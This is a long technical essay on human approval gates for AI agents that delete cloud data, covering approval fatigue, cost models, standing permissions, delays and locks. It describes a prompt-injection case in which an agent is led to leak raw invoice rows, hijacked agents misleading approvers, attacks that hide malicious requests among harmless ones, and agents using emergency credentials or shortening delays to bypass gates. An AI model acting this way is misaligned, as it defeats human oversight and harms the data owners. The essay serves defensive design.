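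People who review an agent's code carefully may not be as careful when approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the less careful code reviewers, too small a difference to mean much.

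Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may hear about more incidents and also approve more, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected diffs, which show which lines changed, were more careful about destructive commands and changes to production settings. A survey can't prove that the diffs caused this, but the finding is consistent with the idea that people review better when they have something concrete to look at.

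Developers say they treat deletions differently. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. A third of those 107 said they had become less careful about requests over time, but 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 23.4% said they would never let an agent delete files. One interviewee asks the agent to explain a proposed deletion and, if the reason is good, prefers to do it personally. These are self-reports, and Anthropic's testers might well have given similar answers.

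Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them do so. Missing or inadequate user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run actions without asking. In 31, the user saw a prompt that didn't explain what the command would do. A few reports fall into both groups.

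Only the 31 cases are about people misjudging a request, and many of those people had little chance of noticing the danger. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain anything. Zhong and colleagues can't say how often approval works, because people seldom report a bad command they refused.

Asking the user is still one of the most common safeguards. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found some form of it in 15 of 21 agent products and complained that it turns users into "OK-button machines".

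### Warnings, sign-in prompts and rare targets

Approval fatigue is older than AI agents. Security researchers have long studied what psychologists call habituation, in which people respond less to a warning after seeing it repeatedly. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of this research, describes an experiment in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 after three exposures. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* looked for the same decline in brain scans, since neurons respond less to something a person has already seen.

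Many companies send a notification to an employee's phone when somebody enters the employee's password, asking them to approve the sign-in. An attacker who has stolen the password can trigger repeated notifications until the employee approves one. Uber said an intruder got into its systems this way in September 2022, after a contractor ignored several requests and eventually accepted one. The platform sent the request to the right device over a separate channel, so the approval was out of band, but it didn't stop the intruder.

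Notifications that only inform people of a login have a similar effect. *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (2022) found that more than 90% of participants did not want a notification for every login, and warned that unnecessary ones teach people that all notifications are unimportant.

Psychologists have also found that people are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it rarely appears, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

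According to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), people who expect few targets miss them mainly because they need more evidence before reporting one, even though they can tell targets from other objects about as well as before. They may also stop searching sooner. Training doesn't seem to prevent this, because earlier studies found similar patterns in radiologists and airport security officers.

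The percentages won't carry over to approvers, who read a few lines of text rather than search a picture. But an approver who has seen a hundred legitimate deletions also has good reason to expect the next one to be legitimate.

### Would a rare gate do better?

Unlike the prompts in Anthropic's experiment, a human gate holds only irreversible operations, contacts the approver on a separate device, and may require a physical touch. No published experiment appears to have measured how often people refuse dangerous requests under these conditions. The closest experiments varied the number of prompts or the information in them.

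| Experiment | Reviewers | Share of requests that were bad | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 testers doing coding work | One planted per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | Half | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequences shown | 20 volunteers | Half | 76% |
| Yan, asked about every action | 34 people without a software background | 7 of 18 | 60% |
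| Yan, asked about some actions | 44 people without a software background | 7 of 10 | 54% |

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues for rare requests by comparing two hypothetical safeguards, one that refers five actions a day to a person and one that refers five hundred. The person who gets five reads each request, but the person who gets five hundred is worn out by the three-hundredth and approves the malicious one, so the safeguard that asks more often is less safe. Anthropic's fall from 17% to 5% supports this argument.

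*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) came closest to testing whether fewer prompts help approvers notice dangerous requests, and found no benefit. Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve all 18 actions, and another only ten, because a model had already let eight harmless ones through. Both groups saw all seven unrequested actions. The group with more prompts approved 40% of them, and the group with fewer approved 46%. One of the seven was the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet, which 35% of the first group and 36% of the second approved.

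Ten prompts in a session of about 11 minutes are not rare, though, and 18 may be too few to tire anybody. The participants also had nothing real to lose, and some may have wanted the $12 travel insurance that the agent offered to buy without being asked. Yan's result is a reason to doubt that cutting the number of prompts is enough, but it is weak evidence about approvers who see a request only twice a month.

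In a third group, people wrote their own rules in advance and chose "ask me" for most kinds of action. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, though this figure isn't directly comparable with the others because they saw only actions covered by their own "ask" rules. They reported feeling as much in control as everyone else, which suggests that an approver's confidence is a poor guide to how much protection an approval gate provides.

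How much attention approvers give a request may matter more than how many requests they get. Anthropic's testers were coding when the dangerous prompt appeared, and a prompt that interrupts work is an obstacle to finishing it. Participants in the other two experiments only had to judge requests, and they refused far more of the bad ones. A request that reaches Maya on her phone, away from the agent's window, is more like a separate task. Answering it also takes some effort, since she has to pick up the phone, read the message and find her key.

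Some evidence suggests that interruptions make people think. *The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior* reports laboratory experiments on mobile payments in which warnings slowed people's habitual confirmations. The delay was longest for medium-risk payments and shorter for high-risk ones. A longer pause doesn't necessarily lead to a better decision.

A gate can also give Maya better information than the bare command that the testers saw.

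But the high refusal rates in the table come from experiments in which bad requests were common. Participants who find something wrong with every second request soon learn to look for problems. By contrast, if Maya gets two requests a month and one in 200 is dangerous, she will see a dangerous one about every eight years, after approving many harmless ones. Sending her fewer requests will tire her less, but whether she expects danger depends on the share of requests that are dangerous. A gate that is rarely triggered may raise that share too, because it leaves out thousands of harmless routine commands.

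Maya may also trust the agent more over time, like the GitHub reviewers whose approvals rose. That trust may be justified for most of its work but misplaced for a dangerous deletion. The dangerous requests that reach her will usually sound reasonable, because a confused agent will explain them as if its mistaken assumptions were true, and a hijacked one may have instructions to mislead her. *Are You Sure?* (2026) tested 303 people and found that many were susceptible to deception through an agent.

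Time pressure also makes it harder for an approver to notice a dangerous request, because the agent is waiting and perhaps a customer is too. In the interviews by Salerno and colleagues, one developer complained that having to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster. An approval step that is seldom triggered removes most of that irritation, but a request that arrives at 3 a.m. during an outage may get even less thought than a routine prompt.

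Touching a key can become a reflex too. If Maya uses the same key to sign in several times a day, she already associates the touch with getting on with her work. *DuoLungo* (Prapty and Tsudik, 2026) studied 2,559 people at the University of California, Irvine, and found that approving a sign-in on a phone took nearly eight seconds on average. That is enough time to confirm a sign-in one has just started, but not to check whether a database is still in use.

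*When information security depends on font size* notes that people may be habituated to a warning they have never seen before if it looks like familiar notifications. Maya could therefore be habituated to a deletion request the first time she sees it if it looks like a sign-in prompt. The platform should give deletion requests a different layout and, if possible, a different gesture, such as entering a PIN that she doesn't use for anything else.

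A well-designed gate that rarely asks for approval probably does better than 13.6%, mainly because the approver can give each request full attention and see what it will do. How much better is a guess, so a company shouldn't assume that its approvers will catch most dangerous requests until it has tested them.

### Showing effects and not just commands

The best evidence on how to improve approval concerns what the approver sees. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) begins with an agent that has instructions to send an outside auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. A malicious note in a document leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. An ordinary approval prompt would show an approved recipient and a harmless file name, so the approver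 would see no reason to object.

In one study, 80 volunteers were divided among four designs for presenting an AI agent's approval requests. Those who saw only a short description of the action approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43%, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's actions reduced it to 33%. The fourth design gave the same facts as the log but explained how they were connected, for example by stating that an attachment contained raw invoice rows. Volunteers who saw this design approved 24% of the unsafe requests.

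Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. The last step, from 33% to 24%, could be chance because only 20 people used each design. With better information, approval of legitimate requests fell from 92% to 86%, and the typical decision took 33 seconds, about twice as long as with the short description. The extra 17 seconds would be annoying for a nightly clean-up job but would hardly matter for the deletion of a live database.

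The same design would suit an agent that deletes a database's snapshots before asking to delete the database. Maya would need a message like "No backups will remain. The same agent deleted two snapshots at 11:40." A list of everything the agent did that day would include the deletions, but she would have to find them and see why they mattered. A cloud platform could generate the message from its own records.

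A summary can be wrong, and an error stated confidently might be worse than no summary. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' software for finding such connections flagged 107 of 120 violations. Hossain and colleagues recommend linking each statement to its evidence and showing where evidence is missing. They say that someone still needs to test whether people notice a false summary.

Extra evidence helps only if the approver uses it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They felt confident but missed hidden defects because their generic checks couldn't have revealed them. For a deletion, the platform can show the most informative facts first, especially the time of the last write and the number of surviving backups.

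### Typing the name

Some services make people type the name of whatever they are about to delete. This forces the approver to look at the name at least once, and because the name changes each time, typing it is harder to do from habit than typing "delete me". This check would help most with slips, such as choosing the wrong volume from a list.

Typing the resource's name gives less protection against a mistaken belief. If the agent has persuaded Maya that orders-live is an abandoned copy, she will type orders-live correctly and destroy it. A name like "postgres-2" would not help her tell whether a volume is still in use. Typing also slows her down, but research on visual search is mixed on whether that helps. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), forcing people to wait before answering did not eliminate the low-prevalence effect,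 while Caruso and colleagues cite work in which a delay reduced the bias behind it. Typing the name takes little enough effort to be worth including, provided the message already explains what the resource is.

### A second approver

Requiring two people to approve a request is a weak check if both are inattentive. If each notices 13.6% of dangerous requests and they judge independently, at least one will refuse about 25% of them. If each notices 76%, the pair will catch about 94%. A second approver adds the most percentage points when each person's detection rate is moderate.

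Two approvers are rarely independent, however. Maya and her colleague read the same message, so anything misleading in it misleads both of them. Each may also relax because the other is checking. Research on paired searchers is inconclusive. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which adding a second searcher reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which adding one did not.

A company can make the second opinion more useful by choosing an approver who knows different things from the first. For example, the engineer who runs the agent knows what the task was for, while the person responsible for the database knows whether anyone still uses it. The platform could also hide the first person's vote until the second has decided, so that the second can't just follow the first.

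### Planted test requests

Airports in many countries already test baggage screeners by occasionally adding a fake image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then telling the screener it was a test. The tests are mainly for training and monitoring, but they may also improve detection.

Becker and colleagues studied this with a simpler task, asking students to look for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary screens contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra screens that each contained a T and gave feedback after each, the students also found more of the Ts on the ordinary screens. A later experiment suggested that feedback alone did not cause the improvement. The extra screens made Ts seem more common, which counteracts the expectation that nothing is there.

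When students had to look for both Ts and Os, planting mostly Ts improved their detection of Ts much more than their detection of Os. A company that tests its approvers only with requests to delete the live database may therefore train them to spot those requests, but not requests to destroy an encryption key or shorten a retention period. Its tests should cover the range of operations that require approval and look like real requests, including a plausible explanation from the agent.

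Some results for planted tests are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier experiments in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback were the only remedy that worked, but they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection compared with having a second person read the scans.

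Running such tests on a cloud platform would be fairly simple. The platform creates a dangerous request, sends it through the normal channel and cancels it whatever the approver decides. It then immediately tells the approver it was a test, so that a team doesn't investigate a nonexistent fault after a refusal. Since real requests are rare, even one test a month would noticeably change what an approver expects.

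The tests would also let a company measure its own detection rate. Testing each of five approvers once a month would produce 60 results in a year. If the approvers refused 30 of the 60 test requests, the true rate would probably lie between 37% and 63%. That range is wide, but it would describe the company's own staff and approval process, which no published study does.

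## What approvals cost and how often to ask for them

A company can work out whether approvals are worth having if it knows its approvers' measured detection rate and what each approval costs. That cost is usually more than the time spent reading the request.

### The cost of one request

In the study by Hossain and colleagues, a typical decision on a request with a full history took 39 seconds when the history was a plain log of events and 33 seconds when the design explained how the events were connected. Both designs were more tiring than an ordinary prompt, scoring about 43 and 44 on a standard workload questionnaire, compared with 27 for the ordinary prompt.

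Recovering from the interruption can take far longer than the check itself. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which programmers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from on-screen interruptions when they had been fixing bugs, and 30 to 60 minutes when they had been working on architecture or security. If Maya is redesigning the payment system when a request arrives, she could lose most of an hour to a three-minute check.

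The person who started the agent loses time too. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. Ten said they often watch the agent for mistakes, though this tended to feel like wasted time, and 11 said they switch to other work. Switching also takes attention, because the user has to keep track of both tasks and the agent may ask for input at any moment. Sending approval requests to a phone at least removes the need to watch the agent's window.

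*When Should Users Check?* (2025) models how often an agent should stop for confirmation. It compares the fixed time each check takes with the time needed to diagnose errors and redo the work if the user checks only at the end. That comparison makes sense for a report or a piece of code, but not for deleting the only copy of a database, which nobody can undo. The check has to come before the deletion, however rarely the user checks other steps.

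An idle agent costs little, but the software running it may not be built to wait. On AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents, a program that stops until a reviewer answers can block the platform's health checks, and the session ends after 15 minutes. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* tells developers to run the wait in the background.

Delay is most expensive during an outage. If a shop loses $1,000 for every minute it is offline and Maya takes 20 minutes to wake up and answer, waiting for her approval costs $20,000. But most urgent repairs don't destroy anything. An agent can restart a server, add storage or restore the previous version of the software without asking, so a gate limited to irreversible operations would rarely delay a repair.

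### When an approval is worth its cost

A simple model compares the loss that an approval prevents, on average, with what the approval costs. An approval pays when

b × d × L > c

where b is the share of requests that are harmful, d is the detection rate, L is the loss from one harmful operation and c is the cost of one approval.

Suppose a harmful deletion would cost the company $500,000 and each approval costs $5, or a little over three minutes of an engineer's time at $90 an hour. These figures and the values of b in the table are illustrative. The detection rates of 13.6% and 76% come from experiments, the first with Anthropic's testers and the second with the best design in Hossain and colleagues' study.

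| Share of requests that are harmful (b) | Loss prevented per request at d = 13.6% | Loss prevented per request at d = 76% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | $34 | $190 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $0.68 | $3.80 |

Even an inattentive approver is worth the $5 if one request in 2,000 is harmful, but neither approver is worth it if the rate is only one in 100,000. The inattentive approver, who has the lower detection rate, breaks even at one harmful request in 13,600.

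The answer is sensitive to c. If each request takes Maya half an hour of concentration, c is $45, and an inattentive approver costs more than she saves even at one in 2,000. Mistaken refusals also cost money. Volunteers using Hossain and colleagues' best design refused 14% of legitimate requests. If each such refusal wastes half an hour, that adds about $6 to the average cost of a request. Maya knows her own systems, so she would presumably make this mistake less often than volunteers judging made-up scenarios.

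An average also understates the value of a gate to a company that could not survive the loss. A company that would close after losing $500,000 of data should count L as more than $500,000, for the same reason people buy fire insurance.

The hardest number to find is b, because a company that has never had a disaster has no record to calculate it from. But b and L vary greatly between operations. Deleting the last backup of a live database and deleting yesterday's test server may both be one-line commands, but the first could easily justify an approval that costs a thousand times more.

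### How more approvals can give less protection

So far the model uses a fixed detection rate. If approvers become less careful as they get more requests, requiring approval for more operations can reduce the total loss that approvals prevent.

Suppose a company requires approval for 20 operations a month, one in 2,000 of them is harmful, and approvers catch 17% of the harmful ones. If each harmful operation would cause a $500,000 loss, the approvals prevent an average of $850 of losses a month (20 × 1/2,000 × 0.17 × $500,000). To be safer, the company then requires approval for 980 routine operations a month as well, of which one in 100,000 is harmful. This raises the monthly cost of approvals from $100 to $5,000. The approvals would prevent an average of $1,683 of losses a month if approvers still caught 17% of harmful operations, but only $495 if they caught 5%.

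Anthropic measured the 17% rate early in a session and the 5% rate after 50 or more prompts. A gate that prompts more often may not have so large an effect, especially since Yan found no benefit from showing people fewer prompts. In this example, the wider gate prevents more losses than the narrow one if detection stays above about 8.6%, but it still costs far more than it saves.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates the same problem with 125 actions that an agent might take. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of requests exceeds a set capacity, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 requests, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64% let 42% through, even though some dangerous actions then ran without review. With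 a capacity of 50, the best share to send was 72%. The simulation assumes that reviewers tire, so it isn't evidence that they do, but it shows how a reviewer's limits could affect the best policy.

An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious request among many harmless ones. In the simulation, when the safeguard referred 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, an attack hidden among 50 harmless actions succeeded 40% of the time. When it referred 26%, such attacks failed until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions. A cloud platform could make this harder by limiting how many requests one agent can have pending and by suspending an agent that suddenly asks to delete fifty resources.

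### How people get rid of prompts

People who find approval prompts annoying may also set up rules to avoid them. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic also says that 5% of users allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly equivalent because a Python program can start other programs. It isn't clear whether those are percentages of all users or only of those who had written a rule.

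Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point either used the mode that skips prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. An earlier Anthropic study, described in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and that people gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. Some of that added freedom probably reflects justified trust. But Zhong and colleagues write that users who turn prompts off accept the risk because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session.

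These users may well be making a sensible trade for most of their commands. Among Anthropic's business customers, those who replaced most approval prompts with an automatic check produced about 25% more pull requests. The customers who switched may have been more productive anyway, but a company that wants to keep its prompts has to weigh them against gains of roughly that size.

A developer can't switch off a gate on the cloud platform from a laptop, but an administrator can switch it off or exempt the agent's account. Once an agent is exempt, d is zero for every request it makes. A gate that covers 20 operations and stays on is therefore better than one that covers 1,000 until an administrator gets tired of the approval requests and disables it.

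### Risk tiers and standing permissions

Amazon's guidance for companies building agents warns that sending every action to a person "produces rubber-stamp approvals". It recommends sorting actions into tiers. Agents can read data on their own, and one reviewer approves low-risk changes. Operations such as payments, data deletion and messages to outsiders get stricter treatment, which can mean one reviewer, several, or out-of-band approval, depending on the company's policy.

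The middle tier is hard to justify under the cost model. A change that is easy to reverse has a small L, and asking a person about every such change uses up attention they need for reviewing deletions.

AWS suggests setting an action's tier from fixed facts, such as the type of operation and the resource, and from signals such as the time of day or a sudden rise in requests. It warns against relying on a language model that has read the same untrusted content as the agent. A malicious web page that causes the agent to mistake a live database for an abandoned copy may also mislead the model. AWS therefore wants ordinary rules to make the decision, with a model's assessment as an optional input that the rules check.

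Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a similar three-step arrangement. The system blocks actions on a forbidden list, runs actions on a safe list, and sends the rest to a person. This is cautious about new operations, which go to a person until someone classifies them, but requests keep increasing if the lists are neglected. Huang and Zhou warn that a very detailed classification becomes a maintenance burden.

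Some requests are too routine to be worth approving one by one. For these, AWS describes "persistent trust grants", in which a reviewer approves a pattern once and later operations that match it proceed without further approval. AWS recommends tying each grant to a specific command, form of parameters or resource, and making it easy to audit and revoke. Riskier operations should either be ineligible or need renewed approval at set intervals. AWS advises against wildcard grants, which approve every future operation of a type. Many of the Claude Code rules that allow any Python program are wildcards in practice.

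A standing permission would suit a nightly clean-up job. Maya could sign one that lets the job delete test databases for the next 90 days. She needs to define "test database" by something the agent can't change. If the permission covers any database whose name starts with "test-", an agent that can rename databases could rename the live one and delete it. Limiting the permission to a separate cloud account that never holds customer data is safer.

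This matters more as agents create more temporary resources. Databricks' *State of AI Agents 2026* (2026) reports that agents now build 97% of database testing and development environments. On Neon, a database service that Databricks owns, agents' share rose from 0.1% to 80%, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Databricks sells databases for agents, so its customers are probably not typical. DAPLab's *Branchable Databases Aren't Ready for Agentic Workloads* (2026) predicts that future agents will create thousands of database branches, which are separate working copies, and discard those they no longer need. Requiring approval for each deletion would make this impossible, and would protect nothing of value if the original data remained elsewhere.

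### A month of requests for one team

No published figures seem to exist for how many irreversible cloud operations a typical team's agents attempt. The estimate below is for a team of five engineers. Its figure of 20 hours a week is the average time Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend with the tool. The other assumptions are guesses, which a team should replace with counts from its own logs.

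| Quantity | Assumption | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work with agents | Five engineers, 20 hours a week each | About 430 |
| Changes to cloud resources | One an hour | 430 |
| Changes that delete data or remove a means of recovery | One change in five | 86 |
| Requests sent to an approver | One in five of those, because standing permissions cover the test environments | 17 |

Seventeen requests a month is less than one per working day. If each costs $5, the team spends $85 a month. If one request in 2,000 is harmful, the approvals prevent an average of $578 of losses a month at a detection rate of 13.6%, or $3,230 at 76%. If each request takes half an hour of concentration, the monthly cost rises to $765, and the approvals save money only if approvers catch a larger share of harmful requests than Anthropic's testers did.

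This result depends on the standing permissions. If the same team's agents discarded 2,000 database branches a month and each deletion needed approval, the extra requests would cost $10,000 a month. The 17 important requests would make up less than 1% of the total, and approvers could easily overlook them.

An experiment with software installation suggests how much a narrow rule reduces the number of approval requests. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) had an agent install 53 "skills", which are packages of instructions for agents. Their gate, a product of their company Pheo, stopped the agent 170 times, or 3.2 times per skill. Letting ordinary shell commands run would have left 25 stops, about one for every two skills. Of those, 22 were for running code from the internet, two were for reading credentials, and one was for a destructive command. The last was a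 false alarm, triggered by text the agent was writing into a file. A rule limited to destructive commands would therefore have interrupted a person only once in this test, though installing software isn't the same as managing a cloud account.

### Earning autonomy through clean approvals

Another way to reduce requests is to stop requiring approval for actions that have been approved consistently. Taneja and Weber's system counts consecutive approvals separately for each type of action on each resource, and a refusal resets the count to zero. Once the count reaches N, the agent no longer has to ask about that type of action on that resource.

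Many systems would simply set N at ten. Taneja and Weber calculate it from the failure rate that the company is willing to tolerate, ε. An agent that fails at that rate has a (1 − ε)^N chance of getting through N actions without a failure. They choose N so that this chance is no more than 5%:

N = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − ε), rounded up

A tolerance of 10% requires 29 clean approvals (N = 29). The product still ships with a default of ten, which isn't enough to rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%.

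Because each refusal resets the count, a person usually has to review many more than N actions. With p = 1 − ε, the expected number is:

(1 − p^N) ÷ ((1 − p) × p^N)

| Type of action | Tolerated failure rate | Clean approvals in a row (N) | Expected number of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing documentation and tests | 10% | 29 | 202 |
| Ordinary shell commands | 5% | 59 | 392 |
| Changing business logic or dependencies | 2% | 149 | 965 |

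These totals assume that the agent fails exactly as often as the company will tolerate. An agent that fails less often would need fewer reviews to qualify. For changes to business logic, an agent that fails 0.5% of the time would need about 222 reviews instead of 965.

The formula also shows that the rule delays a bad agent more than it excludes one. An agent that fails 10% of the time has only about a 5% chance of passing 29 actions in a row on any one attempt, but it can try again after each refusal. It will eventually succeed, after 202 reviews on average.

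The count also depends on how many failures the reviewer notices. If reviewers catch only 13.6% of them, an agent that fails 10% of the time will appear to fail 1.36% of the time. Keeping its chance of passing by luck at 5% would then take 219 approvals in a row, not 29. Taneja and Weber also point out that a clean record shows how the agent performs under review, but an agent that earns autonomy no longer has a reviewer. If the reviewer was catching the bad cases, performance may get worse afterwards.

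Taneja and Weber rule out earned autonomy for irreversible operations. In their system, 13 of the 33 types of action, including destructive commands, software deployments and changes to access permissions, always need approval however good the agent's record is. The arithmetic supports this rule. An agent would need 5,990 clean approvals in a row to show that fewer than one request in 2,000 is harmful, which would take 29 years at 17 requests a month.

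### Absent approvers, lost keys and emergency access

Somebody has to be available to approve requests. Amazon's Multi-party approval requires a team of at least three approvers and at least two votes, according to AWS's *Create an approval team*, so a two-person company can't use it. A gate for agents needs only one approver. Because the agent makes the request, either founder of a two-person company can be the independent approver. But if both founders are unavailable, for example because one is ill and the other is on a plane, nobody can approve anything.

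Larger teams can run out of approvers too, which is why AWS recommends running its test approvals every 90 days. If too few approvers remain to reach the required number of votes, the team can't approve new members either. AWS's *Troubleshooting* says the customer must then open a support ticket, describe the effect on the business and wait for AWS to review the case. The same can happen if somebody deletes the identity service that approvers use to sign in.

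AWS's guidance for agents recommends asking someone else when an approver doesn't answer in time and, if that fails, normally blocking the operation. That is usually the right default for a deletion, since the company can still delete the data later. Lost security keys are easier to plan for. Yubico's *Simplifying break glass account security with YubiKeys* recommends registering two keys for each emergency account and storing them separately. Yubico profits from selling the second key, but the advice is sound and applies to ordinary approvers too.

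Every approval system also needs an emergency way in, usually called break-glass access, for when the normal one fails. According to Microsoft, a company that requires approval for all its administrator roles can lock itself out if no administrator is active and it has named no other approvers, because nobody can approve the first activation. AWS's *Break-glass access for Amazon EKS when federated identity fails* describes how a failed sign-in system can lock engineers out of the servers they need to repair it. One payment technology company tested an independent emergency route across more than 50 AWS accounts before a large migration, which it completed without a lockout.

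Microsoft recommends at least two emergency accounts with permanent, full administrator rights. It advises excluding them from policies that could block sign-in and protecting them with a different authentication method from the one administrators normally use. It also suggests keeping the credentials in fireproof safes in separate locations, alerting other administrators at every sign-in, and testing the accounts at least every 90 days. Maintaining these accounts takes staff time even if no emergency happens.

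An agent that found the credentials for an emergency account could use them to bypass the approval gate, so a company should keep them on hardware keys and never in a file, script or password manager that an agent can open. Microsoft's advice to use these accounts only from a secure, dedicated workstation also helps, as long as no agent runs on that workstation.

Staff may be tempted to use the emergency account whenever ordinary approval is slow. Microsoft recommends reviewing every use to determine whether it was a drill, a real emergency or misuse. If staff use it every month to delete old backups, the company probably needs more approvers or a better standing permission.

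## Delays, locks, undo and automatic review

A company can also reduce approval requests by making fewer operations irreversible, or by having software review those that remain. It can delay deletions, lock copies so that nobody can delete them early, give the agent a reliable undo, or run a classifier on each action. All four let the agent continue without waiting for Maya, but each can fail in a different way.

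### Delay

AWS's waiting period for encryption keys, described earlier, shows how delayed deletion works. The key stops working at once, any alerts the customer has set up go out, and AWS destroys the key only if nobody cancels the deletion before the period ends.

Cutting off access first is the most useful part of a delayed deletion. When Maya gets an approval request, she has to predict whether anything still needs the key. The delay lets her find out, because programs that depend on the key start to fail while she can still restore it. Engineers call this a scream test, because they turn something off and see who complains.

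A delay also removes much of the time pressure. If a request wakes Maya at 3 a.m. with an agent waiting, approving it is the quickest way to get back to sleep. If the key has 30 days left before deletion, she can ask her colleagues in the morning. Anyone who notices a problem during the delay can also object, even if they aren't an approver.

The drawback of a delay is that the data is deleted if nobody responds, whereas an unanswered approval request expires and leaves the data intact. A delay therefore depends on somebody reading the notice, and some notices lack important details. AWS lets customers create an alarm that goes off if anything tries to use a key during its waiting period. According to AWS's *Create an alarm that detects use of a KMS key pending deletion*, the email reports that the alarm's state has changed from OK to Alarm but doesn't name the key or the operation, so the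 recipient has to look those up in the log.

That alarm also goes off only when something tries to use the key. An alert about the scheduling itself would come sooner. In *Monitor and remediate scheduled deletion of AWS KMS keys*, Khanal and Pulipaka describe a way for AWS customers to watch for it. A good notice would name the resource, the agent and the deletion date, and include a link to cancel. It should go to several people, and not only to a mailbox that an agent sorts.

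A delay also fails if the agent can shorten it. The caller chooses the waiting period for an AWS key, so an agent in a hurry can cut the default 30 days to seven. AWS's *Schedule key deletion* explains that a customer can enforce a minimum. A policy statement like this one refuses any request for less than 30 days:

```
"Effect": "Deny",
"Action": "kms:ScheduleKeyDeletion",
"Resource": "*",
"Condition": {
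  "NumericLessThan": {"kms:ScheduleKeyDeletionPendingWindowInDays": "30"}
}
```

This works only if the agent can't edit the policy, so the company should keep it somewhere the agent's credentials don't reach.

The waiting period should be longer than the longest time that nobody is likely to look. A 48-hour delay that starts on a Friday evening ends before the office opens on Monday, and a seven-day delay could end during a holiday.

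Access stops as soon as a deletion is scheduled, so a delay doesn't prevent an outage. If an agent schedules the live database's key for deletion, the shop may go offline within minutes. But Maya can cancel the deletion, re-enable the key and still have all the orders.

### Locks

A retention lock makes the platform block deletion until a set date, no matter who requests it. It is stronger than the Azure resource locks described earlier, which an owner can remove.

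Amazon's S3 Object Lock protects individual versions of objects in a versioned bucket. In governance mode, users with a special permission can still delete a locked version. In compliance mode, nobody, including the root user, can delete a locked version or shorten its retention period, although users can extend it. The only way to delete the data early is to close the AWS account.

AWS Backup Vault Lock does the same for a vault of backups. Its compliance mode starts with a cooling-off period of at least three days, during which an administrator can still remove the lock. After that, neither the customer nor AWS can remove it. Similarly, once a customer turns on purge protection for an Azure key vault, nobody can turn it off or override it, including Microsoft.

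A lock is the most reliable of the four measures against a confused agent or a thief with a stolen token, because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention. An agent can still hide a locked S3 object with an ordinary delete request, though an administrator can easily reverse that. More seriously, an agent can destroy the key that encrypts a locked backup, which makes the backup unreadable even though nobody can delete it. The company therefore has to lock the key too or protect it in some other way. The agent also must not be able to close the account, because closing it defeats Object Lock.

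The most obvious cost of locking backups is storage. Suppose a company makes a full backup of one terabyte every night and pays $23 per terabyte a month. Storing 30 copies under a 30-day lock costs $690 a month, and storing 365 copies under a one-year lock costs about $8,400 a month. Backups that store only what has changed are much cheaper, but the company still can't delete them early to save money.

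Applying a lock can itself be irreversible. At the same price, an agent that put a ten-year compliance lock on 1,000 terabytes would commit the company to about $2.8 million of storage. A company that lets agents create locks should therefore set a maximum lock period, which it can do in S3 through the bucket's policy.

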